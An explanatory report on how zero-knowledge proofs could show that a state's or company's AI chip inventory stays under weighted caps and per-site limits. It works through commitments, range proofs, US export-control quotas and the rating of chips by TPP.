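# Zero-knowledge proofs of weighted and per-site limits on AI compute

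## What is to be proved, and what a zero-knowledge proof can show

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic procedure that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that hidden data satisfy a stated condition without revealing anything else about the data. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and the cryptocurrency Zcash later used it for payments that hide their amounts.

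Such proofs might also be useful for agreements about artificial intelligence. Large AI systems run on accelerators (AI chips), which are processors built mainly for AI calculations, such as GPUs and TPUs. The United Nations policy brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size of a party's computing resources among the claims a verification system might have to check. A state or company that has accepted a limit on its accelerators may be willing to show that it keeps to the limit, but unwilling to reveal how many chips it owns, which models they are, and where they are located.

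### Four claims about a chip inventory

Suppose that two states each own 77,000 accelerators, and that the market offers three types of chip: A, B and C. The parties have agreed on a rating for each type, a number that says how much one chip counts: 5,000 for A, 16,000 for B and 36,000 for C. These figures are invented. Their scale is that of Total Processing Performance (TPP), the US export-control rating, which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation. The first state keeps its chips at three sites:

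| | Type A | Type B | Type C | Chips | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 260 million |
| Site 2 | 0 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 35,000 | 660 million |
| Site 3 | 10,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 122 million |
| All sites | 30,000 | 40,000 | 7,000 | 77,000 | 1,042 million |

The second state owns only type C chips. Its weighted total, the number of chips of each type times that type's rating, summed over all types, is 77,000 × 36,000, or 2,772 million. That is about 2.7 times the first state's capacity from the same number of chips.

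A limit on the *count*, say 80,000 chips, would therefore treat two very unequal states alike, whereas a limit on the *weighted total* (the cap) distinguishes them. With a cap of 1,200 million, the first state's total is 158 million below the cap and the second's is more than twice the cap.

Neither claim addresses concentration, so an agreement could add a *site limit*, an upper bound on the weighted total at any one facility. If the limit is 700 million, Site 2 passes narrowly. The remaining claim concerns the *largest cluster*. A cluster is a set of chips connected well enough to work on one task, even if they are in different buildings. If the first state connected Sites 2 and 3 with a fast link, its largest cluster would total 782 million, although no site had grown. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in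 distributed training to let many data centres act as one, so this claim may eventually matter more than the site limit.

A proof of any of these claims covers only the figures the prover has committed to, not the chips themselves. A state that leaves 20,000 accelerators out of its figures can still produce a flawless proof about the rest. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies claims whose truth depends on an outside source, such as a doctor's judgment or a laboratory test. It proves that no zero-knowledge method can cover all such claims, and that one can if the source digitally signs each answer. The paper is about the output of AI systems, but the number of chips in a hall is also an outside fact, so someone the verifier trusts has to vouch for it.

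### Fixing the figures

Before proving anything, the prover has to fix its inventory figures so that it cannot use one set for the cap and another for the site limit. It does this with a commitment, a short value that binds it to hidden data. The prover feeds a message *m* (here a chip count) and a random number *r* into a public function and publishes the result, *C*. Later it may open the commitment by revealing *m* and *r*, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check them. A good commitment is *hiding*, meaning that *C* reveals nothing about *m*, and *binding*, meaning that the prover cannot open *C* to a different message.

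The simplest construction uses a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits, so that nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same hash. The commitment is the hash of *r* and *m* together. The random number *r* is essential because a chip count lies between zero and perhaps a million, and without *r* a verifier could hash every possible count and look for the match.

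Rivals may distrust each other's hash functions. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) describe a warhead-tracking system that hashes every message with both an American and a Russian standard and concatenates the results. A cheat would have to break both functions to alter a committed record. The scheme protects secrecy less well, because if either function leaked its input, the other could not prevent it.

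A Pedersen commitment, which the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991, uses arithmetic in place of hashing. The parties fix a large prime and two public numbers, *g* and *h*. To commit to a number *m*, the prover picks a random number *r*, computes *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*, and keeps only the remainder after division by the prime. In a toy version, the prime is 23, *g* is 2 and *h* is 3. Committing to the count 3 with the random number 4 gives 2^3 × 3^4 = 648, which leaves a remainder of 4. Committing to 5 with the random number 2 gives 2^5 × 3^2 = 288, which leaves 12.

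Multiplying the two commitments gives 48, which leaves a remainder of 2, and 2 is also the commitment to the count 8 with the random number 6. So anyone can add hidden numbers by multiplying their commitments, without opening them. This property, which hash commitments lack, is very convenient when the quantity of interest is a sum.

In the toy version, the pair (10, 10) produces the commitment 4 just as the pair (3, 4) does, and every possible count produces it when paired with a suitable random number. No amount of computing power can therefore extract the count from the commitment alone. The prover, however, is bound to its count only as long as it cannot find a second pair that produces the same commitment. With a prime of 23, finding one takes a minute on paper. In the groups that real systems use, with around 10^76 elements, no known method can find one on present computers, though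 a large quantum computer could.

A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, lets the prover open one site's record without opening the others. With a single commitment to the whole inventory, the prover could open only everything or nothing. To build the tree, the prover commits to each site's record separately, giving the leaves L1, L2 and L3, and adds a fourth leaf, L4, which commits to an empty record. It hashes L1 with L2 and L3 with L4, then hashes the two results together. The final value, the root, commits the prover to all the records. To show an inspector the record of Site 2, the prover hands over that record with its random number, the leaf L1, and the joint hash of L3 and L4. The inspector recomputes the root and compares it with the original, without seeing the records of Sites 1 and 3.

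*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes such a tree for North Korea's nuclear sites. The tree has a leaf for each of 151,200 grid points, spaced about a mile apart across the country, whether or not a site is there. It therefore doesn't reveal how many sites exist, and 18 hashes connect any leaf to the root. If the United States suspected a facility at certain coordinates, North Korea could open only the leaf for that point to show whether it had declared a site there.

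### Turning a limit into equations

Opening a commitment reveals its contents. A zero-knowledge proof leaves it closed and establishes a condition on what is inside.

Every such proof separates public input, which both parties see, from private input (the "witness"), which only the prover sees. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a method for proving claims about the training of language models, the model's declared architecture, its claimed score and a commitment to its weights are public, while the weights themselves are private. In the chip example, the ratings, the cap, the site limit and the Merkle root are public, while the nine counts in the table and the random numbers are private.

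The condition itself has to take the form of additions and multiplications. This rewritten condition is the circuit, and each of its equations is a constraint. For a site with *a*, *b* and *c* chips of the three types, one constraint reads

5,000*a* + 16,000*b* + 36,000*c* = *w*

where *w* is the site's weighted total. Further constraints recompute the commitments from the counts and compare the result with the public root. Without them, the prover could run a correct calculation on figures unrelated to its declaration.

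Circuits do their arithmetic modulo a large prime *p*, often about 77 digits long. The numbers run from 0 to *p* − 1 and then return to 0, like the hours on a clock. This keeps the calculations exact, but it also makes *p* − 1 behave exactly like −1 and removes the notion of "less than". The state with 77,000 type-C chips has a true total of 2,772 million. If it enters *p* − 100,000 as its number of type-B chips, the circuit in effect subtracts 1,600 million. Every equation still holds, and the total comes out at 1,172 million, which is under the cap.

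A range proof closes this gap by showing that a hidden number lies between two bounds, usually using its binary digits. The prover supplies 20 private binary digits for each count. For each digit *d*, the circuit contains the constraint *d* × (*d* − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Another constraint requires the digits, weighted by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, to add up to the count. Twenty binary digits can represent numbers only up to 1,048,575, so the prover cannot use *p* − 100,000 as a count.

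The circuit checks the cap in the same way, by subtracting the total from 1,200 million and requiring the difference to fit into 31 binary digits. For the honest state the difference is 158 million, which fits. For the state with only type-C chips it is −1,572 million, which modulo *p* becomes a number with about 77 decimal digits and does not fit. The true total is also far too small to reach *p* and wrap around to zero, because every count is below about a million and every rating is below 65,536.

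These checks take little computation. Range proofs for the nine counts, the cap and the three site limits need 314 constraints in total. Recomputing the commitments takes much more. Perry and Zhukov put a proof that one leaf belongs to a Merkle tree at roughly 826,000 constraints with the American standard hash, and at 4,050 with Poseidon, a hash function designed for circuits.

### What the verifier may conclude

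A short protocol for Pedersen commitments shows how to prove something about a number without revealing it. The prover has published the commitment *C* = 4 from the toy example and wants to show that it knows the count (3) and the random number (4) used to make the commitment.

1. The prover picks two fresh random numbers, say 5 and 7, and sends *T* = 2^5 × 3^7, which leaves a remainder of 18.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge *e*, say 6.
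3. The prover answers with *s* = 5 + 6 × 3 and *t* = 7 + 6 × 4. Exponents in this small system start again at 11, so *s* = 1 and *t* = 9.
4. The verifier checks that 2^*s* × 3^*t* equals *T* × *C*^*e*. Both sides leave 13.

An honest prover always passes, and this is *completeness*.

A prover who does not know the secret can prepare an answer to at most one challenge. If it could answer two different challenges for the same *T*, it could find the count by subtracting one answer from the other, so it would already know the count. A prover without the secret therefore has a 1 in 11 chance of success here, and a negligible chance in a group of realistic size. This property is called *soundness*, meaning that a cheating prover has almost no chance of getting a false claim accepted.

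The exchange is *zero knowledge* because the verifier could have written it alone, by choosing *e*, *s* and *t* at random and calculating the *T* that fits. A record that anyone can fabricate without the secret holds no information about the secret. The live exchange convinces the verifier only because the prover had to send *T* before seeing *e*. Practical systems usually replace the verifier's challenge with a hash of the preceding messages, so that the proof becomes a file that any number of parties can check. Proofs for whole circuits are much more complex but are designed to give the same guarantees.

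Proofs about chip inventories need a stricter form of soundness. *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for proving how a company trained a prediction model, requires this form, called *knowledge soundness*, which means that if the verifier accepts, the prover must possess a valid witness. Ordinary soundness guarantees only that a valid witness exists, which would be useless with Pedersen commitments. Every count fits every commitment with some random number, so an inventory that is below the cap and fits the commitment exists even for the state with 2,772 million. The prover must therefore prove that it *knows* such an inventory, and the binding property then ensures that it knows no other.

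### Do inventories need hiding?

A zero-knowledge proof is worth building here only if the inventory deserves protection, and some specialists doubt that it does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes declarations about the ownership of computing capacity from declarations about its use. Records of use contain model weights and algorithms, the core property of an AI company. Ownership declarations describe data centres, and Baker and colleagues consider them less sensitive because a competitor gains less from them directly. An adversary might use them to choose military targets, but deterrence and shielding could reduce that risk, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar one.

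They add that states could choose to protect ownership declarations with the same confidentiality techniques as records of use. The proposed techniques are Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets a chip run an approved program on data its operator cannot read, and computing clusters whose security both sides can confirm. They do not propose zero-knowledge proofs for this purpose.

Other proposals would drop secrecy altogether. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and mounting cameras, and that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers an agreement under which states report the existence, location, specifications and identifiers of their advanced AI chips to an international organisation. Under *Article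 VII* of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the parties accept continuous on-site verification at declared computing centres.

The argument for hiding what a declaration contains comes mostly from nuclear diplomacy. Philippe and colleagues observe that the United States wanted a complete declaration from North Korea at the outset, but that to North Korea it would be a target list if the talks collapsed. Glaser and Philippe (2017) note in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* that most states are reluctant to make baseline declarations of warheads at all. An article in Lawfare extends the point to AI, where states and companies limit what they reveal because they have competitors.

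The Soviet precedent is less relevant than it first appears. Perry and Zhukov recount that arms-control treaties dealt with missiles and bombers because these are comparatively easy to observe, and never tracked individual warheads. Accelerators, like warheads, are hard to observe. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the roof looks the same whether the accelerators inside are type A or type C. The mix of types is probably the part of an inventory most worth hiding, because a rival could infer from it how modern the stock is and, where export controls apply, how well they are working. The locations of the largest sites may be hard to keep secret in any case.

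The value of a zero-knowledge proof also depends on who receives the declaration. If both sides trust an international inspectorate to keep a full inventory confidential, a plain list is enough to check the limits. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when the verifier is the rival, or when a state has to commit itself before it is ready to admit inspectors. Inspectors still have to compare the figures with the chips, but the proofs can reduce how much of the inventory they need to see.

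### Existing designs

As of October 2026, no published design or prototype appears to apply zero-knowledge proofs to an inventory of AI chips. Related work concerns computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing systems by what they prove: that a model produced a given output, that a developer carried out each step of training correctly, or that the training had some property, such as added noise that protects privacy.

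Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, come closer to compute regulation by proposing proofs that a training run stayed below a compute threshold. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) has a similar aim but proposes a tamper-proof processor beside each chip, which would support claims such as "less than *X* total FLOP" (arithmetic operations) without giving exact figures. Both proposals cover what chips do, whereas a cap or a site limit also applies to chips that are switched off.

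The closest existing work is again on nuclear arms control. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), outlines how a state could show that it is within a limit on deployed silo-based missiles, using cryptographically protected declarations and satellite images of empty silos. Perry and Zhukov built a working prototype of a system that gives each warhead a "passport", a chain of records of its movements, maintenance and eventual dismantlement. For every new record, the owner sends a commitment and a proof that the change follows the treaty's rules, for example that a transport took a plausible time. The proof's circuit has about 23 million constraints. On a rented cloud server with 64 gigabytes of memory, a proof took just under 33 minutes to generate, and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds.

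The prototype suggests that proving a chip declaration may take a practical amount of computation, since the arithmetic is simpler than in those transport rules. But it does not include the circuit needed for a cap, which must add up the prover's whole inventory. The proofs that Perry and Zhukov describe each check one update to one warhead, and their commitments hide even the number of warheads tracked.

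## Limits found in rules and treaty drafts, written as exact conditions

Weighted limits on accelerators already exist in law, mainly in US export rules. These rules restrict how much computing capacity a country or buyer may receive, rather than how much a state may own, but they use the same arithmetic as a cap or a site limit.

To write such a limit exactly, let *n*(*t*, *s*) be the number of chips of type *t* at site *s*, and let *w*(*t*) be the rating of type *t*. The weighted total of one site is

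*W*(*s*) = Σ *w*(*t*) × *n*(*t*, *s*), summed over all chip types *t*,

and the party's weighted total *W* is the sum of *W*(*s*) over all sites. In export rules, *s* often stands for a country or a buyer instead of a building, which leaves the formula unchanged.

### Quotas for countries and companies

Most of the examples come from the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Department of Commerce, issued it in January 2025. The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal. Every other country received a quota, measured in total processing performance (TPP).

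The quota was 790 million TPP per country for the years 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 Nvidia H100s at roughly 15,825 TPP each. The Bureau could raise it by up to 100 percent for a country that gave security assurances. It would normally approve licences up to the quota and refuse them beyond it. As a condition:

Σ *w*(*t*) × *n*(*t*) ≤ 790,000,000

where *n*(*t*) is the number of type-*t* chips licensed to the country since the start of 2025.

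This did not cap the country's whole capacity. A company that met strict security requirements could become a "validated end user", and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that the chips of such companies did not count against the country's quota. Companies with a national authorisation, which covered a single country, had a separate quota there, and it rose over time:

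| Period | Quota per company and country (million TPP) | H100s at 15,825 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
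| 2027, all quarters | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The H100 column contains round numbers, so the officials presumably chose a number of H100s first and then converted it to TPP. The figures are cumulative, so a company could have 5,064 million TPP in a country in 2027 in total, including what it already had there. Several such companies could operate in one country. In the last quarter of 2026, a country that had used its own quota of 790 million TPP and hosted two of these companies at their limits would have had about 9,336 million TPP, nearly twelve times its quota.

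The Bureau derived these quotas from the size of the clusters that train the largest AI models, and set them about twelve months behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. It was therefore concerned with the largest cluster, but the quota applies to all of a company's compute in a country. A countrywide total is easier to count, and safer if a company can link its data centres, but it is stricter than necessary for a company with many small, unconnected sites.

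For companies based in the United States or a partner country, the Bureau used shares in place of fixed numbers. Such a company could obtain a universal authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. It then had to keep at most 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and at most 7 percent in any single country there. A US company also had to keep at least half of its total at home. The 7 percent limit reads

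100 × *W*(*s*) ≤ 7 × *W*, for every country *s* outside the partner group.

Multiplying both sides by 100 removes the fraction, which suits a circuit.

Unlike a fixed limit, a share limit depends on a company's total capacity. Suppose one company owned the three sites in the earlier example and only Site 3, with 122 million TPP, was in such a country. Site 3 would hold 11.7 percent of the company's 1,042 million TPP, which breaks the 7 percent limit. The company could comply by removing chips from Site 3 or by adding about 701 million TPP at home, which would bring its total to 1,743 million. A company at exactly 7 percent would break the limit if it retired old chips at home. A share limit keeps most of a company's capacity in trusted countries but doesn't cap the amount in any other country.

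The quotas never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Bureau announced it was rescinding the rule. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes this as an informal rescission, in which the Bureau stopped enforcing the rule but by mid-2026 had not removed it from the Code of Federal Regulations. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the Bureau withdrew a final rule in March 2026 that was meant to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect".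 The Bureau planned to rescind it formally by the end of September 2026.

### The low-volume exception

The Diffusion Rule also contained an exception for small orders. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), a buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year without a licence. The limit covered shipments from all exporters together. It applied to the "ultimate consignee", which the Bureau defined as the ultimate parent company that owns the chips, so a company with ten subsidiaries could not receive ten allowances.

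The condition is that a weighted sum stays under a constant. Before each use of the exception, the exporter had to obtain a certificate in which the buyer stated that it had not yet received 26.9 million TPP that year. This wording does not prove the condition, because a buyer that has received 26 million TPP can truthfully sign the certificate and then order another 5 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to address this in its explanation of the Diffusion Rule by asking the buyer to certify as well that the new order would not take it over the limit, but the prescribed text of the certificate omits that statement. A circuit would have to add the new order to the earlier ones before comparing the sum with the limit.

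Like the rest of the Diffusion Rule, the exception was apparently still in the regulations in mid-2026, but exporters could hardly rely on it. According to Pillsbury, a general decision not to enforce such a rule suspends eligibility for licence exceptions, among other things.

### The 50 percent test for exports to China

A weighted limit that the United States does apply came a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau has considered applications to export chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau case by case, where it previously presumed a refusal. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Among other things, the exporter must show that the aggregate TPP going to China and Macau will be "no more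 than 50 percent" of the aggregate TPP of the same products shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The US figure runs from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. As a condition:

2 × Σ *w*(*t*) × *n*(*t*, China and Macau) ≤ Σ *w*(*t*) × *n*(*t*, United States)

If the application covers one type of chip, the chip's TPP rating cancels from both sides and the test simply compares numbers of chips. With several types, the result depends on how one reads the rule. Suppose an exporter has shipped 100,000 chips rated at 8,000 TPP and 10,000 chips rated at 20,000 TPP to US customers, and wants to send only the stronger type to China. If each type must pass separately, it may send up to 5,000 chips. If the types count together by TPP, it may send up to 25,000, because half of the US total of 1,000 million TPP is 500 million. However, the Bureau's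 introduction to the rule describes the test in terms of product shipped and does not mention TPP. If the types count together by number of chips, the exporter could send up to 55,000, which have more computing power than everything it shipped to US customers. The phrase "the same advanced computing commodities" in the legal text favours testing each type separately, but does not settle the question. The text also leaves unclear whether an exporter must include other exporters' shipments of the same chip to China.

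The exporter must tell the Bureau how many units it has shipped to US customers and provide evidence for the comparison, and the Bureau may check the figures by any method it considers appropriate. An independent laboratory must also test every shipment, though it may test a sample rather than every chip. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the transaction. It confirms the technical specifications, including TPP, and so checks the ratings *w* in the formula. It does not confirm the shipment totals, so the counts *n* depend on the exporter's records.

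### Five forms of condition

These limits, together with the duty to register large sites, take five forms. For each form, the table shows the statement a party would prove in zero knowledge. *C*, *L* and *T* are fixed numbers, and the ratings are public in all five.

| Form | Condition | Example | Also public | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum under a constant | *W* ≤ *C* | 790 million per country; 26.9 million per buyer and year | *C* | All counts and the total |
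| Ratio of two sums | 2 × *W*(China and Macau) ≤ *W*(United States) | The 50 percent test; the 25 percent limit outside partner countries | The permitted ratio | All counts and both sums |
| Every site under a constant | *W*(*s*) ≤ *L* for every *s* | A company's quota in each country | *L* | All counts and each site's total |
| Every site under a share of the total | 100 × *W*(*s*) ≤ 7 × *W* for every *s* | The 7 percent limit | The permitted share | All counts, each site's total and the overall total |
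| Every site above *T* on a register | If *W*(*s*) > *T*, then *s* is on the register | A duty to declare large data centres | *T* and the register | All counts, the totals of registered sites, and everything about smaller sites |

A proof that a sum is below a constant gives the verifier an upper bound on the party's capacity, while a proof about a ratio or a share doesn't reveal the party's size, since a company with a thousand chips and one with a million can pass the same test. Proofs of ratios or shares therefore protect the party better, but are of little use to a verifier who worries about absolute capacity. The protection disappears if the verifier knows one of the sums from another source. If a company published its US sales of H200s, a proof that it passed the 50 percent test would also prove that its exports to China were below a known number.

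Registration is the only one of the five conditions that requires a party to disclose individual sites. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* needs a condition of this kind so that its inspectors miss no large computing centre. The Diffusion Rule had a loosely similar condition for buyers in partner countries. Each buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips on to forbidden users, but the exporter had to send this certificate to the Bureau of Industry and Security only if the buyer received a cumulative 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. In a proof, the registration condition reduces to a site limit, with the prover showing that every unregistered site has at most *T*.

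None of these export rules needed a zero-knowledge proof, because companies gave their figures to the regulator. Twice a year, a validated end user had to give the Bureau "a complete facility-specific chip accounting" with the quantities and types of its chips, which is essentially the table *n*(*t*, *s*) in plain text.

### What a drafter has to settle

A circuit checks a fixed condition, so the drafters of an agreement can't leave ambiguities for an official to resolve when a case comes up. They have to decide beforehand exactly what *n*(*t*, *s*) counts and how the comparison works. The US rules leave several of these questions open.

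A limit's total depends on whether it counts installed, owned or licensed chips. The Bureau called the country quota an "installed base" allocation, but its formula adds up the chips it has licensed, installed or not, and leaves out chips exported before 2025. A country that already had 100,000 H100s would therefore have started at zero. The introduction to the rule allows deductions for chips that fail, get lost or change hands, but the legal text on country quotas doesn't mention them. The 7 percent limit covers chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries own. Ownership is probably too narrow a basis for limiting what a state could do with its chips, since a state can also use chips that a foreign company owns on its territory.

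Spare chips and chips in transit need a separate rule. The Diffusion Rule exempted chips in a manufacturer's warehouse from the country quotas, but required validated companies to report chips they had transferred and not yet installed. In the three-site example, suppose the state moves the 2,000 type-C chips at Site 3 to Site 2. If chips in transit count at their destination, Site 2 rises to 732 million and immediately breaks the site limit of 700 million. If they count at their origin, Site 2 breaks the limit when they arrive. If they count nowhere, the state's total falls by 72 million until they arrive. Counting them at the destination is the safest choice for a site limit, because every chip is still counted and the violation shows before the chips are in use.

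A limit must also specify when the chips are counted. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for the chip accounting on 1 February and 1 August, but another paragraph of the Diffusion Rule sets 15 January and 15 July for inventory reports. The rule expressly tied only the limit on US companies' capacity abroad to the reporting dates, so it is unclear whether a company could exceed the 7 percent limit between reports. Annual allowances also let a buyer combine two years' allowances within days. Under the low-volume exception, a buyer could have received 26.9 million TPP on 31 December and the same amount on 1 January, or about 3,400 H100s in total. Applying the allowance to every twelve-month period would prevent this, but the prover would then have to commit to the date of every delivery.

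The choice between "less than" and "at most" matters when a total exactly equals the limit. In the introduction to the Diffusion Rule, exporters using the low-volume exception must report shipments of "more than" 3.2 million TPP, but the legal text refers to shipments "of" 3.2 million. Exact ties are likely when a limit starts out as a round number of chips. At a rating of 15,825, a company with 40,000 H100s has exactly 633 million TPP, the quota for the first quarter of 2025. It complies if the condition is "at most" but not if it is "less than". A circuit can check either condition if the totals are whole numbers, because "less than 633,000,000" then means "at most 632,999,999".

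Rounding can matter more. If the parties rounded the H100's rating up by one point, to 15,826, the same 40,000 chips would come to 633.04 million and exceed the quota. If they rounded shares to whole percentages, a company with 5,000 million TPP in total and 7.49 percent of it in one country would be counted as within a 7 percent limit, though it exceeded the limit by the equivalent of about 1,500 H100s. The simplest remedy is to fix every rating as a whole number in the agreement and compare unrounded sums, as in 100 × *W*(*s*) ≤ 7 × *W*, so that only the ratings themselves are rounded.

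## Agreeing how much each chip counts

A chip's rating is partly a measurement and partly a decision about which kind of performance matters. US export rules rate chips by how fast they multiply numbers, and most private estimates of computing capacity do the same. This choice favors some chips, and the parties that own them, over others.

### From data sheet to rating

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. In the formula for TPP, "MacTOPS" is the number of these multiply-and-add steps that a chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak, in trillions:

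TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the operations per second on the data sheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. Most chips can work with several lengths, and the formula uses the one that gives the highest result.

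For the H100, Nvidia lists about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. (The US quotas imply 15,825, apparently from a less rounded figure.) With 8-bit numbers, the chip performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second, and 1,980 × 8 is also 15,840. If the formula left out bit length, a manufacturer could double a chip's rating by quoting its speed with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

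The manufacturers' published figures for some other chips give these results:

| Chip | Peak operations per second (trillions) | TPP | H100-equivalents, by 8-bit operations | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 (16-bit) | 4,992 | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 (16-bit) | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 (16-bit) | 15,840 | 1 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 (16-bit) | 15,840 | 1 | 4.8 |
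| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 (16-bit) | 36,000 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia GB300 (per GPU) | 15,000 (4-bit) | 60,000 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 (16-bit) | 12,800 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, calculates how many H100-equivalents a chip counts as by dividing its peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The article attributes this method to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, and estimates China's stock at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The unit is easier to picture than TPP. For instance, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the threshold in a November 2026 US rule on rented chips at roughly 760 H100s, which would be about 12 million TPP.

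The two units agree for every chip in the table except the GB300. TPP uses a chip's best number format, while the H100-equivalent always uses 8-bit operations. A GB300 therefore counts as 3.8 H100s by TPP and 2.5 by 8-bit operations. Under a cap of "100,000 H100-equivalents", a party could own about 26,400 GB300s if the unit is measured by TPP and 39,600 if it is measured by 8-bit operations, so an agreement that uses the unit has to define it.

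A newer chip does not always have a higher rating. Huawei announced 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the Ascend 950, the successor to the 910C. That makes its TPP 8,000, about half an H100's and well below the 910C's. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reached a similar figure.

### What operations per second leave out

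On older chips, halving the bit length doubles the speed, so it doesn't matter which format a rating uses. On the GB300, going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers triples the speed. Whether the extra speed should count depends on how many developers work with 4-bit numbers. IFP, a US think tank, estimated that unrestricted exports of the H200 to China would shrink the US advantage in computing power to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide because both Chinese demand and the adoption of 4-bit formats are uncertain.

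Sparsity is simpler, but it causes mistakes. Many chips can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, and manufacturers often advertise the resulting speed, typically twice the normal one. The TPP formula excludes this speedup because few models have zeros in the right places. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* lists a B200 at roughly 10,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity. Nvidia's figures are about 9,000 trillion with sparsity and 4,500 trillion without. A rating table that used ChinaTalk's figure would rate each B200 at 80,000 TPP instead of 36,000.

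Memory matters most for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The chip must read the model's weights and its record of the conversation from memory to produce each piece of an answer, and the arithmetic units often wait for this data. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's rating but more memory bandwidth, so it is the better chip for some inference work. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, although IFP describes it as essentially a memory-heavy H100. Memory capacity matters as well as bandwidth. AMD's MI450X and MI455X have the same speed and bandwidth, according to PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs*, but the MI455X has 432 gigabytes of memory to the MI450X's 288, so it can hold bigger models or serve more users at once.

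Links between chips matter most for training, which spreads one model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. ChinaTalk puts the combined memory bandwidth of a group of eight B200s at 64 terabytes per second and the network bandwidth at only 14.4, so moving data between chips is comparatively slow. The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only to chips with fast links. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with slower links, which it could sell to China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the criteria with simpler ones that no longer included link speed.

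### Two stocks with the same total

ChinaTalk's article on unequal compute describes two hypothetical countries that each own 2 million H100-equivalents. "Nvidiana" has about 1.55 million chips. About 300,000 are the newest Nvidia types, housed in a handful of data centres with fast links, 600,000 are H100s and H800s, and the rest are older. "Huaweiopolis" has about 7 million chips. Only 50,000 are the newest types, scattered across several clusters. Another 450,000 are older Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend 910B, and nearly 6.5 million are weak chips such as the H20.

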